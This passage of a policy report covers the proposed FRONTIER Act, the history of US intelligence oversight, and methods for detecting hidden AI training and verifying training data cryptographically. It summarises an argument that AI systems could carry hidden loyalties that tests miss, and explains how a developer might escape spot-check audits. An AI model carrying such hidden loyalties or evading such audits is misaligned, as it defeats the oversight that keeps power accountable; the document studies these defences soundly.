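Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would put a new under secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of the most advanced models, and it covers internal use in much more detail than the state laws do.

The bill divides developers by size and defines a "large" developer as one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Large developers would have to publish a framework, pay for an independent audit every year and send the under secretary a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. The lower revenue threshold would cover many companies that rely on investors' money, but not those with almost no sales.

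Developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period would also need a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model.

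The FRONTIER Act would also close the gap in incident reporting by requiring companies to report any loss of control over a model, or any theft of its weights, within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

The public would still see only part of this. Companies could redact trade secrets and details of their safeguards, although officials could challenge excessive redactions in the assessors' reports. The quarterly summaries would stay confidential. A developer that supplied a model under confidentiality for national security reasons could delay its public report on that model if it sent the report to the under secretary. A classified version of a commercial model could therefore remain hidden from the public, but a civilian official would know about it.

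One provision of the bill could weaken the assessments by protecting licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work. But an assessor that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be thorough, and the main remaining threat would be losing its licence.

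A civilian agency isn't necessarily more open than a spy agency. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and it also includes CAISI, which reportedly had to stop publishing. The more important difference is that the bill's definitions would be public and a final emergency order would have to include a written explanation of the facts behind it.

The bill could also affect the state laws. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, the Great American AI Act, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could override all three state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes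 OpenAI's similar proposal from the same month, which would write the states' rules into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. Companies would benefit from one set of rules, and the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several respects. The risk is that Congress weakens the federal duties during negotiations but still overrides the states.

By the autumn of 2026 the bill had made little progress. Industry, civil society and labour groups had already opposed the June draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. The House science committee approved a separate bill in June to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026)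 reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Act's sponsors, wanted a committee to work on the text in September and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in.

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse. By then the New York and Illinois laws will be in force, and more developers will be used to sending their summaries to the states.

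## Who oversees classified programmes, and how do abuses come to light?

In the United States, a few congressional committees, a secret court, the agencies' own inspectors and a privacy board have the right to see classified programmes. Congress created several of these bodies after it discovered in 1975 that the NSA and its predecessors had been copying Americans' telegrams for thirty years. State officials generally have no right to see classified programmes, even if they read AI developers' confidential risk summaries.

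### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American censors passed foreign telegrams to military intelligence. In August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to the telegraph companies in New York to keep the telegrams coming. ITT refused at first, but agreed within days, after the visitors suggested that it wouldn't want to be the only company holding out. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, but the executives went ahead on condition that the Attorney General would protect them. Defense secretaries gave them assurances in 1947 and 1949, and the companies apparently never asked again. The arrangement, codenamed SHAMROCK, lasted until May 1975.

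The Army originally wanted the coded telegrams of foreign governments, which its staff picked out by hand. In the 1960s two of the companies switched to magnetic tape, and the NSA began copying the tapes and sorting them electronically. This let it pick out the telegrams of Americans on its watch lists, which by the late 1960s included antiwar and civil rights activists. In the project's last years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by the Senate's Church Committee, adds that no company official could recall asking whether the NSA read American customers' messages. The NSA had needed no new permission, only a faster way to sort the telegrams it already received. An agency that uses a language model on an old archive of intercepts is in much the same position.

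The inquiry found SHAMROCK largely by luck. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, its counsel Britt Snider recalls "fruitless, sometimes comical" attempts to learn anything about the NSA. Then, in May 1975, papers from a separate investigation of the CIA mentioned that the CIA had provided cover for an NSA operation copying telegrams in New York. The Department of Defense's official history *Time of Investigations* credits this find with bringing the NSA into the inquiry, although Snider remembers investigating the agency before then.

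The NSA wouldn't confirm SHAMROCK in June, and in July it offered to brief only two senators. It gave the Church Committee a detailed account in September, after newspapers had printed parts of the story. On 6 November Church read the findings aloud in public over the agency's objections. The following March the NSA reported that it had "discovered" a SHAMROCK file held by a junior employee, although it had assured the committee that it had already examined every relevant document. According to a public hearing of the Church Committee (1975), the companies involved had decided at the outset not to keep any records.

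Very few people inside the government knew enough to object. The NSA's former deputy director, who had run the project, believed that no president since Truman had known about it. The Senate responded by setting up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed FISA, which created the surveillance court.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began building Total Information Awareness, a system to search records such as travel bookings and card payments for signs that someone was planning an attack. DARPA itself made the programme public. After a public outcry, Congress cut off the money in September 2003, and Senator Wyden said that "the lights are out", as Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reported.

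The clause that ended the programme allowed parts of it to continue by exempting counterterrorism tools "as described in the Classified Annex" (Congressional Record, *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, 2003). According to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA*, eight of the office's projects could continue elsewhere in DARPA, while related research moved to a classified intelligence budget.

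Two of the main components went to a research unit at NSA headquarters under new names, Basketball and Topsail. The journalist Shane Harris exposed the move in 2006. One of his clues was a public Defense Department document that described Basketball in exactly the same words as the original contract (Harris, *TIA Lives On*). That month Wyden asked the intelligence chiefs in an open hearing whether they had taken over the projects. Michael Hayden, the former head of the NSA, said he would rather answer in closed session (Democracy Now!, *Total Information Awareness Lives On*).

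This may all have been legal, since Congress had authorised the surviving tools and the same law limited their use to operations abroad or against foreigners. But the public had read that the programme had ended, and only people with access to the classified annex could check what had replaced it. If Congress ever bans an AI programme, the classified part of the bill will matter as much as the public part.

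### The intelligence committees and their smallest briefings

By law, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The committees can summon officials, read classified files and refuse to authorise spending. They could ask which intercepts an agency had used to train a model, and recommend withholding money until they got an answer. Each committee has only a few dozen staff, mostly lawyers, policy specialists and former intelligence officers, to cover all the agencies.

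For especially sensitive covert actions, the president can limit the briefing to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee. The Bush administration briefed a similarly small group on its warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of September 2001. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who was in that group, wrote to the vice president in July 2003 that the programme reminded him of Total Information Awareness. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't assess it without advice, which the secrecy rules prevented him from seeking. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's safe. Most members would have the same difficulty with a briefing on a language model.

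The Pentagon can protect military secrets through special access programmes, which add restrictions to ordinary classification, usually including a list of the people who may know about the programme. It reports on these programmes every year to the committees that handle defence policy and spending, and must notify them before it starts a new one. In the most sensitive cases, the defence secretary can waive the full report and tell only the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee. The intelligence committees might not hear of an AI model in such a programme if the Pentagon regarded the model as a weapon rather than intelligence work.

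The committees are intact in 2026, and Democrats will take over as chairs in January. But the committees have less influence over what the public learns, as the administration showed when it refused the Senate committee leaders' request to release the surveillance court's March opinion.

### What two senators couldn't say

In February 2022 the public learned that the CIA had been collecting data in bulk, including Americans' records, under Executive Order 12333. The source was a letter that Senators Wyden and Martin Heinrich had written ten months earlier, asking the government to declassify a report about the programme. *The CIA has been conducting mass surveillance in the U.S* (Meyer, 2022) notes that the government released only the letter and some recommendations, both redacted.

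The senators could say that there were "serious problems associated with warrantless backdoor searches of Americans", but not what kind of records the CIA held, how many there were or where they came from. The public still doesn't know. According to the recommendations, CIA analysts saw a reminder that a search for an American needed a foreign-intelligence purpose, but they didn't have to write the purpose down.

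According to the letter, the agency had withheld the full extent of the collection even from the Senate Intelligence Committee until the report arrived. Intelligence officials replied that the committee had known about the collection, and that the report concerned the tools for storing and searching the data. If the officials are right, the committee knew that the data existed but not what the agency's software could do with it. This could easily happen again with AI, because a new model can change what an agency can do with an archive even if no files are added.

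The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a debate, so either senator could have read the report aloud in the chamber. He would probably have lost his seat on the committee, and with it his access to future classified information. Wyden has preferred to ask pointed questions and publish warnings, which show outsiders where to look without revealing the secrets themselves.

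### The surveillance court

The surveillance court can demand explanations from an agency, reject its procedures and order it to stop collecting data. The court can also examine software, as the March opinion on filtering tools shows. But it has no authority over data that agencies buy or intercept abroad under Executive Order 12333, so it would never review a model trained only on such material.

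Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hear only from the government. Since 2015 they have been able to call on outside lawyers and technical experts with clearances, but the court has no engineers of its own to inspect an NSA system. It learns of most violations from the agencies and the Justice Department. EPIC (2024) notes that the court has reprimanded the intelligence agencies for failing to disclose breaches. The court is still operating in 2026, but it may soon lose its yearly review of Section 702.

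### Inspectors general after the dismissals

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general are the overseers best placed to examine an AI programme, because they can question staff, read training records and ask for logs. Their offices mainly employ auditors, investigators and lawyers, so they may need outside help to test a model. The defence secretary and the CIA director can halt an investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress when they do.

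In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were illegal but didn't reinstate anyone. The offices still produce reports, but their new heads know that the president can remove them for an unwelcome finding and that a court may not reinstate them.

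### A privacy board with one member

The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) can see classified records on counterterrorism and publish advice, but it can't order an agency to do anything. Its advice has sometimes been influential. In 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended that collection the following year.

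The board was beginning to look at AI when it lost most of its members. In May 2024 it asked for public comments on AI in counterterrorism, and EPIC urged it to find out where the agencies get their training data, who tests their systems and whether supervisors review the logs. One member, Edward Felten, was a computer scientist who could have assessed the answers.

On 27 January 2025 Trump fired Felten and the other two Democrats (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025)). Beth Williams, a Republican, was then the only member of a board that needs three to conduct business. A judge ruled in May that two of the dismissals were illegal (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)), but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that presidents may freely fire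 members of independent agencies (Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*).

In mid-November, James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the board's fired members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). Their chances look poor because the law that created the board doesn't expressly limit the president's power to remove members.

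Staff can still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in 2024. In April 2026 they praised Section 702 and warned that the fall in FBI searches for Americans might cause the bureau to miss threats. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called their work "a BethCLOB report" (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The staff may be right about the searches, but their report was unlikely to persuade the law's critics because no Democrat could amend it or dissent from it.

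The board has also lost its quorum before. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) described members hurrying to finish a classified study of the CIA before that happened.

### Why outsiders rarely reach a court

Someone who suspects that an agency has used her messages might start with a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts properly classified records and anything protected by another statute, such as the one covering the NSA's activities. It also exempts companies' confidential business information, so records of a programme run jointly with a company can be exempt on both grounds. Often the agency will neither confirm nor deny that it has any records, which is known as a Glomar response.

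Someone who sues over a classified programme without documents has to show that it has harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because their work involved talking to foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four. The majority held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the challengers were relying on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target, under which law, and whether it would succeed in intercepting them. It also held that they could not create an injury by paying for flights to avoid using the phone. The dissenters thought interception was so likely that the case should have been allowed to proceed.

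The government had told the Court that defendants could still challenge the law after its ruling, because prosecutors would notify them when using evidence from Section 702. It later emerged that prosecutors hadn't been doing so. They began sending notices later in 2013, and one of these led to the New York terrorism case in which a judge ruled against some of the FBI's searches. Training a model is unlikely to trigger a notice, because prosecutors wouldn't present a model's weights as evidence at trial.

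A leak can supply the proof needed to sue. Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, and in 2015 an appeals court let it sue and ruled that the bulk collection was unlawful.

Even a plaintiff who can show harm may lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three men killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The judges accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. It became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained no obvious technical secrets. In 2021 a court also rejected a case against the NSA by Wikimedia,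 the foundation behind Wikipedia, because it thought the government couldn't defend itself without revealing how its surveillance works.

A trial over an intelligence model poses a real difficulty because it could reveal which languages the model handles badly or whose calls it was trained on. But the engineer in Ohio would probably lose her case before any judge considered whether the NSA was allowed to train on her email.

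### Where a whistleblower can go

SHAMROCK involved only a few people at each company, and none of them came forward. An employee who wants to report a secret AI programme today has more options, but these depend on the employer and on whether the information is classified.

| Who speaks up | Where they can go | What protects them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an intelligence agency | Inspector general; through that office, the intelligence committees | Ban on reprisals, with appeal to a panel of inspectors general | No right to sue over a reprisal; no protection for going to the press |
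| Contractor at an intelligence agency | The same | Similar ban on reprisals, since 2018 | The same, and the agency can stop using the contractor's employer |
| Safety employee of a large AI developer in California | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, anonymous internal channel | SB 53, including the right to sue | Covers dangers of catastrophe and breaches of SB 53 |
| Worker reporting a breach of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office's encrypted reporting tool, open since November 2025 | EU whistleblower law, due to cover AI Act breaches from August 2026 | Doesn't override rules on classified information; little help to staff in America |
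| AI company employee or contractor under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Regulators, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and a route to court | Not yet law |

The official complaint process for intelligence staff is supposed to be quick. An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Classification can delay this much longer. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Congressional leaders didn't see it until February 2026, and the version they saw was redacted. Gabbard denied wrongdoing, and her office blamed the delay on the unusual sensitivity of the material.

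Going outside official channels is dangerous even when a complaint has merit. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive system for analysing intercepted data. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the agency, helped the investigation, which supported much of their criticism. He later spoke to a newspaper, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, which does not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Prosecutors dropped the main charges shortly before his trial, and he pleaded guilty to misusing a computer, but by then he had lost his career.

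SB 53 is stronger in some respects. A company must provide an anonymous reporting channel and update the employee every month. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a reprisal, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers secret training on customers' messages would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that the company broke a law or regulation.

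A company engineer with a clearance is in the hardest position. Suppose she helps an agency fine-tune her employer's model and notices that the files contain Americans' messages that the agency should have deleted. She can't tell California's attorney general, and most of her own managers lack the clearance to hear her. She can go to the agency's inspector general, but if her employer dismisses her, she must rely mainly on the executive branch, which ran the project, for a remedy.

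Other people fall outside the protections. A freelance worker who labels training data isn't an employee under SB 53. A data broker's programmer who sees an agency buy a city's location history may have nothing illegal to report. For intelligence staff, a difference of opinion about policy doesn't count as an "urgent concern".

The people who receive complaints also need some independence. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Brief Warns That Expanded Removal Power Endangers Federal Whistleblowers* (2025) reports that the National Whistleblower Center argued this in the case over presidential firings, which the president won.

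### The case for closed oversight

Defenders of the system argue that officials speak more frankly to cleared overseers than they would in public, and that open scrutiny would tell targets how to avoid surveillance. They can also point to errors that insiders caught. In 1973, two years before Church's inquiry, Justice Department lawyers preparing a criminal case discovered the NSA's watch lists, and the Attorney General told the agency that their legality was questionable. The NSA's new director had already suspended the watch-list reports. The same year, the NSA stopped monitoring phone calls to South America for the drug police, after the CIA concluded that this was law enforcement and withdrew its help.

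The surveillance court provides a better example. In 2011 the government told it that one method of tapping internet cables also picked up messages between people inside the United States. The court estimated that the NSA was collecting as many as 56,000 such messages a year, and ruled that the agency's handling of them violated the Constitution. The NSA tightened its rules and later deleted the older data. More recently, pressure from the court and from Justice Department overseers helped to reduce the FBI's recorded searches for Americans, although it is hard to say by how much because uses of the filtering tool were not counted.

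These cases show that secret oversight can correct a programme without destroying it. They are weaker evidence that it does so reliably, because outsiders know only about the errors that later became public and can't count the ones everyone missed. The corrections also came late. The watch lists had existed for about a decade by then, and the NSA kept monitoring some of the South American phone lines for foreign intelligence until 1975. The public learned of the 2011 ruling only in 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

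In each case, someone could also identify the data involved, whether names on a list, calls on a line or messages in a database. It is rarely possible to identify such data inside a trained model.

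## Could a hidden programme be found and checked without exposing its secrets?

Outsiders can usually find a very large training project, because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. They would probably miss a small one that fine-tunes an existing model on private messages. If an inspector already knows about a programme, its developer can prove some facts about the training data without publishing the data. However, researchers have tested the most practical method for doing this only on small models.

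### What secrecy protects and what it can hide

A developer has good reason to guard a model's weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that anyone with unrestricted access can easily copy them. Research methods are valuable too. According to RAND, an American research institute, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so stealing them could save a rival years of work. The threat is plausible. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that reached that conclusion and circulated in the Trump White House.

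Intelligence agencies have further reasons for secrecy. Publishing intercepts would reveal which phones and cables an agency can tap, and its targets would switch to others. Publishing software flaws that a model has found would help criminals. Wrongly withholding information is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because officials can release it later but can't take it back.

The same secrecy can hide a training set that breaks the law, or a small group's control of a very powerful system. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most serious argument about control. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. AI could remove this check if leaders replaced these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. The builders of a system could also give it a hidden loyalty that tests don't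 reveal, or a few officials could keep the best tools for hacking, persuasion and military planning to themselves. When a programme is secret, outsiders can't check its models for hidden loyalties or prepare for what they can do.

This is conjecture about future systems. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the authors' institute, Forethought, limits the argument to AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. But if the argument is right, waiting for proof would be a mistake, because by then the group might control the people who could investigate it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend audits for hidden loyalties, access for several independent parties, and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier.

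More access also means more ways to steal a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That would protect the weights but reveal the research methods that RAND considers so valuable. Most arguments for secrecy are against publication, but an audit only requires giving someone independent access. An inspector bound to secrecy could therefore largely meet both the need for oversight and the need for secrecy. The arrangement would fail if the inspector answered to the people trying to seize power.

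### The signs of a large project

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model on 100,000 AI chips, each of which needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 megawatts.

That is the average consumption of about 117,000 American households. The figure is somewhat low for the Nvidia H100, the chip researchers use as a unit of computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, based on the rating of Nvidia's servers, which excludes the building's cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes about one kilowatt per chip in normal use and another 60 per cent for cooling, for a total of 160 megawatts. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the project would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB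 53, in about a month.

Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how the research group finds large data centres by looking for chillers in satellite images and comparing them with building permits. The group can then estimate a centre's power from the number and size of the fans, although TechSpot reports that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

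Suppliers of specialised components keep records that can reveal a hidden site, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. To find banned research, governments can look for unusual hiring and chip rentals in financial data, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military itself published over three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, it concludes that the military is buying American chips, as well as models trained on such chips or distilled from American models. This evidence is much better than most of what China's rivals assert about it, but it covers only the purchases the military chose to publish.

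Finding a data centre doesn't show what happens inside it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of one may not show who uses it, because deals between AI companies and cloud providers are sometimes secret.

### How likely is detection?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that outsiders can detect most sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size, a fairly small building has cooling equipment normally found on a very large one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. The threshold rests mainly on one test, using sites whose operators weren't trying to hide them. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and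 missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

The 140-megawatt example is therefore large enough to find, but it could still be missed. It uses about a ninth as much power as the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, which draws 1,246 megawatts according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary facilities that Epoch AI hasn't mapped yet.

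Chip sales are a useful second source, but many chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The model's central assumption is that about a quarter is detected, based partly on research into tax evasion. Even the lowest estimate would be enough for two clusters of the size in the example, but many of these chips were sold in small lots, so it doesn't follow that any such cluster exists.

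The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about what two cooperating governments could achieve. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to audit each other's data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. The plan also estimates, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group stresses that it is very unsure of these numbers, and its members had different intuitions.

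Electricity meters could help to find much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on AI training that would allow an unregistered cluster at most the computing power of 16 H100 chips. Parshall calculates that a cluster of that size would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households, and would stand out on its own meter because it runs day and night. Utilities have found comparable loads before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and the power company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, partly by comparing the electricity entering each part of the network with what customers' meters recorded.

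If the cluster shares a meter with a much larger user, such as a factory, Parshall's method can't detect it directly. Inspectors would have to visit likely sites. In many scenarios they would visit around 30,000 a year, a workload similar to that of the American workplace safety agency. The search would itself involve surveillance. In Sacramento, the utility gave police lists of customers who used unusually large amounts of electricity.

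The chance of finding a hidden programme depends as much on who is searching as on the method. A government looking for a private project on its own territory can demand electricity meter records. A rival state can use satellites and spies. Citizens who suspect their own government can use commercial satellite images and public records, but the programme may be inside a military base that has used a lot of power for decades, so its electricity use might not stand out.

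### Why fine-tuning is so hard to notice

An agency doesn't need 100,000 chips to train a model on intercepted calls. Suppose it fine-tunes a downloaded model with 70 billion weights on 100 billion words, the amount that Unit 8200 reportedly collected. That is about 130 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 130 billion ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 operations.

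Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, could do this in about 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. With 160 chips, it would take ten days and draw about 260 kilowatts, less than 3 per cent of the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Most fine-tuning uses far less data.

The work leaves even fewer signs in a data centre that the agency already runs. Parshall cites research showing that training a model and using it to answer questions produce distinguishable patterns of power use at a facility's meter, so an inspector with access to the meter might notice the training. But the inspector couldn't tell from the meter whose messages were in the training data, and if the agency used retrieval instead, there would be no training to notice.

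A cloud company can observe a hidden programme more closely than a satellite can. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that cloud companies monitor how much computing power and network traffic each customer uses. But Microsoft had that kind of information about Unit 8200 and still needed journalists to tell it what the stored files probably contained.

Physical detection is therefore much better for detecting a small group secretly building an extremely powerful system than for detecting an agency's misuse of private data. To investigate the use of private data, an inspector has to examine the training itself.

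### A fingerprint made before training

Before training starts, a developer can commit to the contents of a dataset by giving an inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of it. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. To cover a whole dataset, the program hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single string is left. This string, called the Merkle root, is the dataset's fingerprint.

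If the dataset has a million documents, the developer can later prove that it included a particular one by revealing only about 20 of the intermediate strings, because a million documents take about 20 rounds of pairing. The developer should add random characters to each document before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short record, such as a phone number, and check the guess.

Hashing takes very little computation compared with training, but it proves only that the dataset hasn't changed since the developer made the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset or used no other data. A search for a document's hash also misses slightly altered copies. If an agency removed the header from the Ohio engineer's email before hashing it, a search for the original email's hash would find nothing. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) adds a log that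 chains the dataset's fingerprint to the model's starting and final weights, and any later change to an entry would break the chain. The paper acknowledges that the log doesn't prove that each training step was correct.

### Checking the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, coined the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that convinces an inspector of which data produced a model's weights. In one approach, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used between saves. The inspector repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights are close to the next saved version. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that checking every interval would amount to repeating the whole training run.

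Checking only a sample is much cheaper. If the inspector checks each step with probability p, a developer that falsified k steps escapes with probability

(1 − p)^k.

If each false step has a 1 per cent chance of being caught (p = 1 per cent), a developer that falsified one step has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, falling to 37 per cent for 100 false steps and below 1 per cent for 500. Spot checks can therefore expose the secret use of a large archive but would probably miss the use of a single email.

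*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of check. At every training step, it records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights, and it reruns about 1 per cent of the steps. Altering the weights between two recorded steps would mean changing so many of them that the summary or the rerun would probably reveal it. An inspector can ask whether a particular document was in the training data and can get reliable confirmation of its absence as well as its presence. In tests, the system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough text to affect a model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues' earlier statistical check was much worse at detecting added text, because the declared data still left the expected traces.

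In Liu and Sharma's main tests, training took at most 19 per cent longer and needed at most 11 per cent more memory. If that held for larger models, the checks could add as much as $57 million to a $300 million training run, but only $1,900 to a $10,000 fine-tuning job. Nobody has shown that it would, since the largest model they tested had two billion weights and ran on two chips. The faster version of the system also relies on a disguised program on the developer's computer to sign the records. The researchers assume the developer can't tamper with this program, but an intelligence agency might be able to.

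The inspector also needs the model's starting weights, but a developer could train a model on stolen data and then present the result as the starting point for an honest run. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* raises this problem, which is serious when a company builds its own models. It is much easier to solve when the company has fine-tuned a public model, because the original is available.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

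A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to a hidden dataset and model weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. The inspector can then ask an agreed question, such as whether the dataset contains a certain document, and learns only the answer.

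Proving every training step gives much stronger assurance than spot checks, but it is very slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving that a model produced a given answer. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 70 billion weights would need up to two hours per step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because some methods change only a small add-on and not the large model itself.

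*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a hidden model scores on texts that the inspector can see. It doesn't identify the training data, so the label "proof of training" can mislead. An inspector could still use intercepted calls as the texts and compare the hidden model's scores with those of a reference model. This would amount to membership inference without seeing the weights, though the weaknesses of that test would remain.

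A proof about arithmetic cannot establish that a judge approved the interception of a call. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied computations that depend on outside sources, such as human judgement or the web. They proved that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such computations, but that one can if the source cryptographically signs each answer. A surveillance court could sign its approvals electronically, and an agency could then prove that every document in a training set had a signed approval. Data that an agency bought or intercepted abroad under Executive Order 12333 needs no such approval, so the court would have nothing to sign.

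### Audits in a sealed computer

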